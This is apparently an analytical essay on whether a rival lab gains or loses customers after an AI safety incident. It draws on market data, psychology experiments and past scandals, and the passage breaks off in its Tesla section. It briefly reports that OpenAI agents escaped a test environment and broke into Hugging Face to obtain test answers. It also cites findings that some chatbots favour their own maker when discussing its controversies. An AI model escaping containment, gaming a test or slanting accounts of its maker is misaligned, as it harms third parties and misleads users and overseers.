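# How AI safety incidents shift market share and change competitors' incentives

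## Two opposite effects of a rival's incident

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models and sell them to largely the same customers. These customers are people who use chatbots and businesses that pay for models to write code or handle support requests. When one company's model fails in public, a competitor may gain or lose.

When an AI company has a safety incident, a rival lab may gain business because some of the company's customers will want a new supplier. It may also lose business, because people who hear that one AI system did something dangerous may trust all of them less. Both effects can happen at once, and which is larger matters for safety as well as for business. A lab has much more reason to care how careful its rivals are if it expects to suffer from their failures than if it expects to pick up their customers.

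A *safety incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to it, and which becomes known outside the company. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives two related definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. An "AI incident" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment, while an "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to such harm. "Safety incident" covers both, but only when outsiders find out, because customers cannot react to an event they have never heard of. There may be many such unknown events, since the incidents that reach the media are probably only a small subset, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page.

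A *rival* is a company that sells a competing product and had no part in the incident. *Contagion* is what a rival loses because the incident makes people think worse of the whole product category. *Substitution* is what a rival gains because customers leave the company that had the incident. The *net effect on rivals* is substitution minus contagion, measured in customers, sales or company value.

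Contagion depends on *collective reputation*, the reputation that companies in a group share because outsiders cannot fully tell them apart. Someone who does not know how Anthropic's chatbot Claude differs from OpenAI's ChatGPT probably has the same opinion of both.

Researchers have measured the two effects together in older industries. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain* describes a study of 242 American software firms between 1991 and 2001. In that period, the US financial regulator took action 16 times against one of the firms for misreporting its finances. On average, the other firms' shares fell by about 2% more than the market's movement would predict. But each accused firm had about 76 competitors, including five or six whose products overlapped almost completely with its own, and those five or six gained. The same may not hold for the big AI labs,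 even though they sell very similar products. A firm's false accounts give customers no information about whether a competitor's software works, but an AI system's failure might, because similar models are more likely to share the flaw.

### A market with two companies

Suppose company A has 60 customers, company B has 40, and nobody buys from both. After A has a safety incident, a fraction *c* of each company's customers stops buying AI products. Then 10% of A's remaining customers move to B.

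B keeps 40(1 − *c*) of its own customers and takes in 6(1 − *c*) from A, which makes 46(1 − *c*) in all.

| Share of customers who leave the category (*c*) | A's customers | B's customers | B's market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 5% | 51.3 | 43.7 | 46% |
| 13% | 47.0 | 40.0 | 46% |
| 15% | 45.9 | 39.1 | 46% |

With *c* at 5%, B loses 2 customers to contagion and gains 5.7 from substitution, a net gain of 3.7. With *c* at 15%, it loses 6 and gains only 5.1. B breaks even when 46(1 − *c*) = 40, which gives *c* = 6/46, or about 13%.

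The last column gives B's *market share*, meaning its part of all customers, spending or use in the market. This is 46% at every level of contagion, because contagion shrinks both companies by the same factor. A rise in B's share from 40% to 46% after A's incident therefore doesn't show whether B grew or shrank. B's share can rise even without substitution. If 10% of A's customers quit AI and B neither gains nor loses customers, B's share rises to 42.6%.

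A company is more likely to lose customers from a rival's incident when the company is large and the rival is small. If A starts with *a* customers, B with *b*, and a fraction *s* of A's remaining customers moves to B after A's incident, B breaks even when contagion is *c* = *sa*/(*b* + *sa*). With *s* at 10%, a newcomer with 10 customers gains customers from an incident at a leader with 90 unless contagion exceeds 47%. A leader with 80 customers loses customers from an incident at a competitor with 20 once contagion passes 2.4%.

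### What the available measures count

Running this calculation on real companies would require each company's customer count before and after the incident, and a record of where departing customers went. Outsiders have only partial measures of these.

Figures for app downloads and uninstalls arrive fastest, often within days, but they are estimates. The app stores do not publish raw download numbers, as AppTweak, a firm that sells such estimates, acknowledges. Sensor Tower combines anonymised data with its own models and other firms' data sets, and Appfigures has made more than 100 major updates to its models to keep up with trends. Uninstalls can overstate the loss of users, because a person who deletes an app can keep the account and use it in a browser. Reports also tend to give the percentage change without the number of uninstalls. Sensor Tower (2026) estimated that ChatGPT's American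 uninstalls rose 295% in a day on 28 February 2026, to about four times the previous day's number. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day (an invented figure), then four in a thousand did so that day. Downloads can overstate the gain in users, since they include everyone who tries an app once and forgets it.

Counts of web visits include people who never install anything, but they can count one person many times, and they miss companies that connect their own software directly to a model. Growth figures also need a baseline. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that Claude's web traffic rose 43% in a month and nearly 300% in a year. Steady growth at that yearly rate would be about 12% a month, so some of the 43% rise might have happened without the controversy.

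For business customers, the main source is Ramp (2026), a corporate card and bill payment company that publishes an index based on the transactions of more than 85,000 American firms. Its *adoption rate* is the percentage of businesses in the sample that pay a given AI company in a given month. A firm with one cheap subscription counts for as much as a firm that spends millions. This is a serious limitation because revenue in this market is so concentrated. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, estimated from Ramp's data that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the two leading labs' revenue. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore lose a tenth of its customers with little effect on revenue, while the loss of a few dozen large customers could do serious damage.

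Payment records also leave out free tools such as Google's Gemini and AI features inside other software (St. Louis Fed, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). They miss employees' personal accounts too. The sample leans towards enthusiasts, and Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that its customers are more likely than other firms to adopt AI. Ramp also changed its method in June 2026, when it published *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, so comparisons over time need some care.

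Because of *multi-homing*, which means using or paying several competing suppliers at once, adoption rates can stay flat even when customers shift a lot of work between suppliers. A firm that already pays both A and B can move all its work from A to B without raising B's adoption rate, and A's rate doesn't fall until the firm cancels. Most customers of the two leading labs pay both. In October 2026, on Kharazian's figures, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI at all, so at least 28.6% paid both, including at least seven in ten of OpenAI's customers in the sample.

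Some adoption measures cannot fall, even when customers leave. JPMorganChase, for example, counts a small business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, though the bank tracks current users separately.

Spending reflects how much customers buy, so it picks up some shifts that adoption rates miss, but it also moves with prices. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, Anthropic's share of token spending among a subset of Ramp's customers rose by 9.2 percentage points and OpenAI's fell by 9.0. (A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and companies bill for model use by the token.) Much of this shift came from prices, though it could have been mistaken for the effect of a scandal. The average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 42%, against 16% for Anthropic's, and Anthropic's share of token volume rose by only 3.7 points. Total volume grew by 37%,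 so businesses were using roughly a quarter more OpenAI tokens than a month earlier. The result also depends on the period measured. For October as a whole, Kharazian reported that token spending grew faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%).

Token counts avoid the price problem but have others. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that sends each request to whichever model the user picks. The count includes both the text a user sends and the text the model produces, including its intermediate reasoning, so a wordier model gets a larger share for the same work. The data exclude models that users run on their own computers, closed internal systems, and most use inside large companies. The data therefore can't distinguish a customer who reacts to an incident by downloading a model and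 running it privately from one who stops using AI. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service that makes changing models easy, so they probably switch faster than most customers would.

Payment and token data don't distinguish a supplier that a company is trying out from one it depends on. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, tried to distinguish them using a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Of 75 enterprises using OpenAI's tools for building agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps), 52 named them as their main platform, as did 17 of 45 using Anthropic's. Whether a supplier is a company's main platform directly affects how hard it would be to leave after an incident. The survey measures change poorly, though. Its respondents select themselves, and the leading platform went from Microsoft in the spring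 to Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August as the sample changed.

Surveys of people and firms cover the free users that payment data miss, but the results depend heavily on who is asked. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* cites one survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and another in which 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI.

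Of all these, the adoption rate best reveals contagion, because its denominator is every business in the sample, not just those that buy AI. In the example, it would show B's drop from 40 customers to 39.1 as a fall. But real AI markets are growing. Overall adoption among Ramp's businesses rose by 12.1 points in the year to September 2026, about one point a month, so a moderate loss of trust would look like a month of slower growth. Identifying it as contagion would require knowing how fast adoption would have grown without the incident.

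### Three kinds of event

Commentary on AI companies' troubles often runs together three kinds of event that move customers for different reasons.

In a harmful failure, an AI system does damage or nearly does. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how the agents got out of a closed environment during a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers. During those five days the public did not know whose agent it was, so any distrust could fall only on AI agents in general, and no customer could leave OpenAI over the attack.

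The law defines this category more narrowly than customers probably do. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four types in the statutes involve actual harm, such as injury or death, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face break-in may not fit the fourth. A researcher who counted only legally reportable incidents could therefore leave out the break-in, one of the best-known AI failures of the year.

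ChatGPT uninstalls surged in February 2026 after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War, although no model had malfunctioned. Users objected to OpenAI's choice, and Anthropic had publicly made the opposite one, so this dispute over values distinguished the two companies, whereas a technical failure might have led users to distrust both. One would expect such a dispute to cause plenty of substitution and little contagion, and Sensor Tower did find Claude ahead of ChatGPT in American downloads. This is decent evidence that AI customers can move quickly when they are angry, but weak evidence about what they would do after an accident.

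When a government order takes a product off the market, customers leave whatever they think of it, because they can no longer use it. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration of this method showed.

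An official who accepted that defence might lift the order, or might extend it to OpenAI. Two weeks later, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI restricted its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The order against Anthropic may not have been the cause, since the president had already signed an executive order that month on vetting advanced models. But a rival can evidently lose sales because of how officials view the whole category, even when its customers' opinion of it has not changed.

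## Why people blame other AI systems for one system's failure

An incident at one company lowers people's opinion of another if it reminds them of the other company and seems to be evidence about it. Marketing researchers call these two conditions *accessibility* and *diagnosticity*. If a chatbot invents a court case, a lawyer who uses a different chatbot will probably think of their own chatbot and suspect it of the same fault, because the two work in much the same way. If the first chatbot's maker cheats on its taxes instead, the lawyer might still think of the second company but has much less reason to suspect it of doing the same.

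*When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on when a brand's scandal damages beliefs about competing brands. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), a scandal spreads to competitors if the company is typical of its category or if the scandal concerns something typical of it. For example, trouble with Burger King's hamburger meat could lower people's opinion of Wendy's. By this reasoning, a failure of ChatGPT, the first chatbot many people think of, should cast more doubt on competitors than the same failure of an obscure chatbot.

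Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes a study of hypothetical crises. In the study, a small chain's crisis hurt big-name brands more than a big-name brand's crisis hurt small chains. Perhaps people think of the big names first when they think about restaurants. If AI works the same way, a newcomer's incident could do a leading lab a lot of harm while bringing it few new customers.

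In *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) argue that people group companies that build or use AI by industry, type of organisation, country of origin and how the companies present themselves to customers. When Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI, for instance, European concern extended to other American technology companies. An American lab's failure might therefore hurt its American rivals more than its Chinese ones.

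Researchers have identified five kinds of crisis that people tend to see as faults of generative AI in general: misleading content, job losses, technical failures, privacy breaches, and discrimination. After *Sports Illustrated* published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names in 2023, other publishers that used AI, such as BuzzFeed, also faced scrutiny. Cases like this are mostly evidence of criticism and press coverage, not of lost customers. Most also involve companies that use AI rather than develop it, and customers can more easily distinguish those companies from the technology.

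A rival that fears being blamed too can deny that it has the same problem. The denial gives people a reason to think the rival is different, which lowers diagnosticity, but it also links the rival to the scandal in their minds, which raises accessibility. A denial should therefore help a company that people already suspect, but could backfire for one that nobody had connected with the incident.

The content of a denial also seems to matter. In *Alleviating Negative Spillover of a Brand-Harm Crisis*, Yu compared "sensegiving" denials (roughly, those that help people understand why the competitor is different) with "sensehiding" ones. In three experiments, sensegiving denials reduced the spillover more, and their advantage tended to be greater when the two brands were closely related. Wang and Laufer likewise advise a company to describe how its technology or processes differ from those that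 failed.

The big AI labs build similar models in similar ways, so they may find this advice hard to follow honestly. An accused company can also undermine its rivals' denials, as Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 could have done by presenting the weakness as common to public models.

### Experiments with failing algorithms

People seem to infer more about other algorithms from one algorithm's failure than they infer about other people from one person's failure. Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference* and tested it in 13 preregistered studies (with plans recorded in advance) with 3,724 participants. In the basic design, each participant read about either an algorithm or a person failing at the same government job, then judged how likely a second algorithm or person, respectively, was to fail at similar work elsewhere.

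Study 1a used a news story about an algorithm that cut home care for an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read the same story with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". All participants then rated how likely Kentucky's algorithm or employee was to miscalculate disability benefits, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Studies 1b and 1c did the same with other stories and other groups of people.

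| Study | Participants | Failure in the story | Work they judged | Rating of algorithm B | Rating of person B | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 205 online workers | Disability benefits, Arkansas | Disability benefits, Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 1b | 300 people representative of the US | Benefit payments, UK | Social Security, Arkansas | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 1c | 202 people with technology backgrounds | Fraud checks, Michigan | Fraud checks, own state | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

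The effect size *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. An effect of 0.35 is modest. If we pick one participant at random from each group, the one who read about an algorithm will give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Strikingly, though, the effect was just as large among people with technology backgrounds.

Every participant in these studies read about a failure, so the half-point gap measures how much more an algorithm's failure counts against other algorithms than a person's failure counts against other people. It doesn't measure how much the news lowered anyone's opinion of algorithm B, and some participants may have expected algorithms to do worse from the start.

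*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include a comparison without misconduct. About 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that either deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work or installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, again from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to do them.

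The malicious version raised the chatbot's own rating by 1.9 points and the rating of chatbot assistants in general by 1.2, so nearly two thirds of the damage to one chatbot's reputation extended to all of them. For humans the figures were 2.6 and 0.8 points, or less than a third. But the difference between the two group effects, 1.2 and 0.8, was not statistically significant, so the evidence that blame spreads between AI systems is stronger than the evidence that it spreads more between them than between people.

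In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and the groups were AIs in general and humans in general. Participants still held misconduct by an AI called Ezal against all AIs, but they did not hold misconduct by a human called Ezal against all humans. So a name alone does not protect other AI systems. But nobody had heard of Ezal before, so the name had none of the associations of a real brand.

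### Why AI systems seem alike

Longoni and colleagues think the extra blame comes from a belief that algorithms are all much the same. In Study 2, 502 people rated how similar to each other they expected the algorithms, or the people, doing this kind of government work to be. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46, a large difference (*d* = 0.96). Perceived similarity accounted statistically for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in predicted failure. But participants rated similarity after judging the second algorithm, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. Scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no detectable difference to how much people generalised.

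Study 3 is more convincing because it changed the belief that algorithms are alike. Some of its 403 participants read that different states used different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the predicted failure rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.45 for a person. If participants had just disliked algorithms, this information should not have lowered the rating. However, participants were also told outright that these algorithms would be hard to put in one homogeneous group, which is close to telling them the answer. People would have more reason to doubt a lab that made the same claim about its own model.

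Human oversight also removed the effect. In Study 5, when the second algorithm only made a first calculation and a person made the final decision, participants rated failure at 4.30, against 5.39 for an algorithm acting alone and 4.60 for a person. AI agents might therefore be more prone to contagion than chatbots, because customers buy agents largely so that people don't have to approve every step. A rival that keeps a person in charge of important decisions could have an advantage after another company's agent fails, if customers know about the oversight.

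Another possible explanation is that people believe AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different contexts for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In each, people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, and this belief appeared to be the reason.

The two explanations suggest different remedies, though both could be right. If people blame other AI systems because they all seem similar, a rival should explain how its system differs. If people do so because they think AI can't learn, the company at fault could protect the whole industry by showing convincingly that it has fixed the problem. That belief may be weaker among people who use chatbots, because they regularly see new versions.

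### Fear of self-driving cars after the Uber crash

How people rate imaginary assistants and distant benefit offices may not predict how they react to a death in the news. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In polls by the American motoring organisation AAA, the share of drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and from 49% to 64% among millennials (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*).

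The April poll covered more than 1,000 adults, so a 10-point rise is unlikely to be sampling error. Since AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, the rise looks like contagion, with fear spreading from Uber's cars to other companies' cars. But Uber's crash was one of several widely reported incidents in those months, and opinion was already changing a lot. In early 2017, a year before Herzberg's death, 78% of drivers were afraid, a larger share than in the weeks after it. AAA expected trust to keep rising and falling with high-profile accidents.

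The poll also did not ask about individual companies, so drivers could have become more afraid of self-driving cars in general and still have come to prefer, say, Waymo's to Uber's. Very few of them could have bought a ride in a driverless car in 2018, so companies had hardly any customers to lose or gain. The same caution applies to later accidents, such as the Cruise robotaxi crash that Wang and Laufer use as their main example of a technical failure.

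### From government algorithms to ChatGPT and Claude

The algorithms in most of these experiments had no brand, and the people they affected had no choice of supplier. Someone who distrusts the state's benefits algorithm can at most decide not to apply. In three further studies by Longoni and colleagues, people were less inclined to apply for government services after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's, with effects ranging from 0.27 to 0.55. A dissatisfied ChatGPT user, by contrast, can open Claude within a minute, so the same distrust might lead them to switch.

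Study 7, one of the smaller studies, is closer to a market setting. In it, 299 people read a story that blamed miscalculated unemployment benefits on an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. They also thought people had made most of the brand's decisions.

A chatbot is both an algorithm and a brand, and it is not obvious which one people have in mind when it fails. How much they blame other AI systems probably depends on which it is. People could attribute OpenAI's deal with the Department of War to the company's leaders, but the break-in at Hugging Face looked much more like something AI did, even though OpenAI had set up the test.

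Blaming the AI may also protect the company at fault. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in which people punished a brand less for harm caused by an algorithm than for harm caused by a person. If this result and the tendency to blame other AI systems both hold for AI labs, a failure that people blame on the technology would let the careless lab keep more of its customers, leaving fewer for its careful rivals, who would also take more of the blame.

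Daily use should make customers harder to frighten, at least about ordinary errors. The Beta-Binomial model, a common mathematical model of learning, treats a belief about accuracy as a count of remembered or imagined successes and failures. Suppose a regular user remembers 200 good answers out of 210, and so expects the chatbot to be right 95% of the time. If this user counts a rival's widely reported error as one more failure, the estimate stays at about 95% (200/211). A newcomer with 4 good answers out of 5 would go from 80% to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same news could put off potential customers without driving away existing ones.

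Real people appear to revise their beliefs even more slowly than the model implies. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Within each task, participants changed their estimates of its accuracy at roughly half the rate that the evidence justified. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. The study involved only one AI, but for carry-over between different systems the paper cites *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

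Users' good experience with an AI system does much less to preserve their trust in it after a rival's rare disaster. Two hundred helpful answers are decent evidence that a chatbot is useful, but almost no evidence about whether an agent built on the same model would break into another company's computers once in a million tasks. A regular user knows little more about that risk than a newcomer does, and a rival's incident may be the most informative evidence either has.

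Customers may also be less prone to contagion than the public because they are more comfortable with technology. In Study 4 of *Algorithmic Transference*, the extra blame for algorithms was statistically significant only among people who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 on discomfort with new technology, where the average was 3.4. People who pay for AI probably score lower, so polls of the whole population could show a bigger loss of trust than sales do. Large business customers differ even more from the people in these experiments, most of whom earned less than a dollar for reading a short story and answering questions about it. A company that spends millions on AI can test its own supplier's model for the same fault before deciding whether to leave.

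No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how learning about a failure at one named AI lab affects people's trust in another. Researchers could run one without much difficulty. They could show some participants a report of an incident at OpenAI and others an unrelated article, then ask both groups about Claude, Gemini and AI in general, and let them choose a subscription. They could also test the distinction that Study 7 suggests by varying whether the report describes the incident as the fault of the model or of management.

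*Corporate Loyalty* (2026), the closest recent work with named companies, tested chatbots rather than their users. It asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek tended to treat their own maker's controversies more favourably than other models did, but the paper found no such evidence for Google, Meta and Alibaba. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an OpenAI incident may therefore get a milder account than someone who asks Claude, which could make OpenAI's customers slower to leave.

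## What past scandals did to innocent companies' sales

Sales figures are a better guide than experiments to what customers do after a scandal, because people in an experiment can give opinions without having to buy anything. Economists have estimated how scandals in several older industries affected companies that had done nothing wrong. The most detailed of these studies is about Volkswagen.

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the Volkswagen Group of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimated how the scandal affected US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the German makes outside the group. Nobody had accused these makes of cheating at the time.

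Their first method was *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change over the same period in a group it did not affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual sales growth at the innocent German makes went from 5% before the scandal to −3% after it, while growth at non-German makes went from 4% to 5%. German growth fell by 8 percentage points and non-German growth rose by 1, so the difference-in-differences is −9 points. Subtracting the non-German change removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market, such as fuel prices. The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups' growth would have changed by the same amount without the scandal. That is plausible here because the two groups had grown at similar rates for years.

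The real result was close to the invented one. Across 2,150 monthly observations from January 2011 to August 2016, sales growth at the innocent German makes fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to non-German makes. It fell by 8.4 points for non-diesel cars, so buyers avoiding diesel cannot explain most of the drop.

The scandal also affected non-German makes, since some people who would have bought a Volkswagen will have bought a Ford, so this result does not isolate contagion. Let *C* be the sales that the innocent German makes lost to contagion, *G* the sales they gained from Volkswagen's customers, and *N* the sales that non-German makes gained. The difference-in-differences is then (*G* − *C*) − *N*. Without contagion it would be *G* − *N*, which should be positive, because someone who decides against a Volkswagen is more likely to buy another German car than a Ford. The result was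 negative, so there must have been some contagion, but this method cannot show how much.

### Separating contagion from substitution

To measure each part, Bachmann and colleagues built a model of how households choose cars. Each household scores every car and buys the one with the highest score, or buys none. The score depends on the car's price, weight, power, fuel economy, country of origin and fuel type, and on the household's own taste. A household that likes one German car can be more likely to like another. After the scandal, scores can shift for Volkswagen Group cars, for other German cars and for diesels.

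The data were national sales from 2010 to 2016, excluding 2015, and surveys in which buyers named the car they had bought and the alternative they had "most seriously considered". The second answer shows where customers go when their first choice becomes less appealing. Researchers could easily ask AI customers the same question.

After the scandal, the average score of the other German cars fell by 0.327. Adding $10,000 to a car's price lowers its score by 1.59 on average, so buyers would pay about $2,057 less (0.327/1.59 × $10,000) for a car from a company that had done nothing wrong. They would pay $3,057 less for one from the Volkswagen Group.

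Bachmann and colleagues then recalculated US car sales for 2014 with different combinations of these shifts, holding prices fixed. The table gives the results for BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together. Its last column comes from INSEAD Knowledge's *How the Volkswagen Scandal Turned ‘Made in Germany’ Into a Liability*, in which one of the researchers describes an earlier version of the study.

| Effect on the innocent German makes | Vehicles per year | Share of 2014 sales | Value (2021 revision) | Value (earlier version) |
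|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reputation | −244,607 | −34.6% | −$11.2 billion | −$26.5 billion |
| Changed taste for diesel | +1,300 | +0.2% | +$0.1 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Substitution away from Volkswagen | +77,342 | +11.0% | +$3.4 billion | +$22 billion |
| Net effect | −165,965 | −23.5% | −$7.7 billion | −$5.2 billion |

As expected, customers who left Volkswagen favoured other German makes. This substitution alone would have raised those makes' sales by 12%, against less than 1% for Japanese, Korean and American makes. But contagion, the damage to the reputation of German cars, reduced their sales by about three times as much as substitution raised them.

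The 34.6% drop is simulated. It estimates how much BMW and Mercedes would have lost in American sales from the damage to their reputation if nobody had switched to them from Volkswagen. Their actual American sales did not fall by a third.

The split between the parts is also uncertain. Between versions of the paper, the estimated gain from substitution fell from $22 billion to $3.4 billion, while the net loss grew from $5.2 billion to $7.7 billion. The published version, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), keeps the $2,057 and 34.6% figures, but the $2,057 has a wide margin of error. If we treat the effect of price as known exactly, its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $4,200 to a gain of about $100.

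The two methods also give different net effects. The model gives a loss of 23.5%, but the difference-in-differences suggests that the innocent makes' sales fell by only about 9% relative to those of non-German makes, which barely gained from Volkswagen's trouble. And because the affected group has only three makes, anything else that hurt BMW's and Mercedes's sales in 2016 would look like contagion. The net loss seems to be between a tenth and a quarter of sales. The evidence that the innocent makes lost sales overall is fairly good, since both methods find a net loss in both versions.

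### A loss without suspicion

Buyers do not seem to have suspected BMW or Mercedes of cheating, but they apparently liked German cars a little less. Google searches for Volkswagen rose sharply after the news, while searches for the other two stayed within their normal range. On Twitter, the negative share of posts about Volkswagen went from 3 percentage points below its August level to 26 points above it. For the other German makes, the negative share hardly moved, but the positive share fell by 3.5 points from an August average of 12.3%.

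Buyers had no good reason to suspect the other German carmakers. The university tests that led to Volkswagen's exposure had included a BMW, which passed. But German carmakers had long advertised "German engineering" as something they shared, so when Volkswagen discredited it, the others' sales suffered too.

So an AI lab may not escape contagion by showing that its model does not have a rival's flaw. The proof might reassure people who suspect the flaw, but it would not obviously help with people who have simply become less keen on AI. The Volkswagen case also shows how hard it is to predict which group people will blame. The scandal was about diesel engines, yet buyers turned against German cars, and the estimates showed no clear sign that they turned against diesel. After an AI incident, people could blame chatbots, AI agents, American labs or AI as a whole, and nobody has measured which.

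### Similar products with a shared fault

The toy safety problems of 2007 extended beyond one company. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, up from 152 in 2006. (The published version of the main study, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), gives 212 instead of 276.) About half of the toy recalls were for lead, usually in paint. China made 95% of the recalled toys and most of the toys Americans bought.

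*Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) studies sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007, using purchases recorded by a panel of more than three million consumers. It focuses on the Christmas season, when Americans buy about half their toys. Makers that had recalled a type of toy, such as preschool vehicles, sold about 30% less of that type than they otherwise would have. Makers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys at Christmas 2007 than in earlier years.

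The 25% drop in innocent makers' sales matters more for contagion than the 30% figure, but the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers estimated the 30% by difference-in-differences, comparing toys that had a recall with toys that had none. They could not do the same for the innocent makers, because 12 of the 13 types of infant and preschool toy had at least one recall, which left no unaffected part of the market for comparison. The 25% therefore comes from comparing sales between years, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the drop the recalls caused. A weak economy might explain some of it, but video game sales rose by about 43% that year, and in an October poll a third of American adults said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls.

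Two of the biggest recalls had opposite effects on sales of other companies' toys. In June 2007 RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys because of lead paint. Other firms' Thomas vehicles then sold 43% less at Christmas than the year before, after adjusting for sales early in each year. That was twice the fall for toys unrelated to Thomas, RC2 or vehicles. In August Mattel recalled 967,000 toys, many of them *Dora the Explorer* and *Sesame Street* figures. Different kinds of Dora toys from other companies sold over 40% more. Parents could easily confuse one Thomas train with another, whereas a child who wanted Dora could have a different kind of Dora toy. These are simple sales comparisons without statistical tests, but the contrast is large.

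The effect of a recall also depended on its news coverage. Recalls that led to fewer than ten newspaper articles in the following month had no detectable effect on the maker's own sales of that type of toy. Recalls that led to more than a hundred cut those sales by roughly 35%, although all of them were Mattel's.

Other product failures have also tended to hurt the most similar competing products. *The Impact of Food Safety Incidents Across Brands* (Bakhtavoryan, Capps and Salin) cites one study in which car recalls hurt other manufacturers' similar models, and another in which a drug's problems reduced sales of other drugs in the same therapeutic class.

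Similarity spreads blame to rivals, but it also makes their products better replacements. The leading chatbots do much the same work, and people tend to assume that algorithms are alike. One would expect both strong contagion and strong substitution after an AI incident, but similarity alone does not determine which is larger.

### When the fault belongs to one company

Tesla's rivals gained when its chief executive, Elon Musk, put off many of its customers. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and became increasingly identified with Republican politics, while Tesla's best customers were Democrats. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in American counties with more and fewer Democratic voters, before and after the purchase, using data from March 2020 to April 2025.

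An ordinary difference-in-differences did not work here. Even before October 2022, Tesla's sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties than elsewhere, so the trends were not parallel. The researchers tried two ways round this problem:

- They assumed that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line, and measured how far sales departed from it. By this method Tesla lost 1.02 million sales up to April 2025, and other makers' electric and hybrid cars gained 1.00 million, or 17% of their actual sales.
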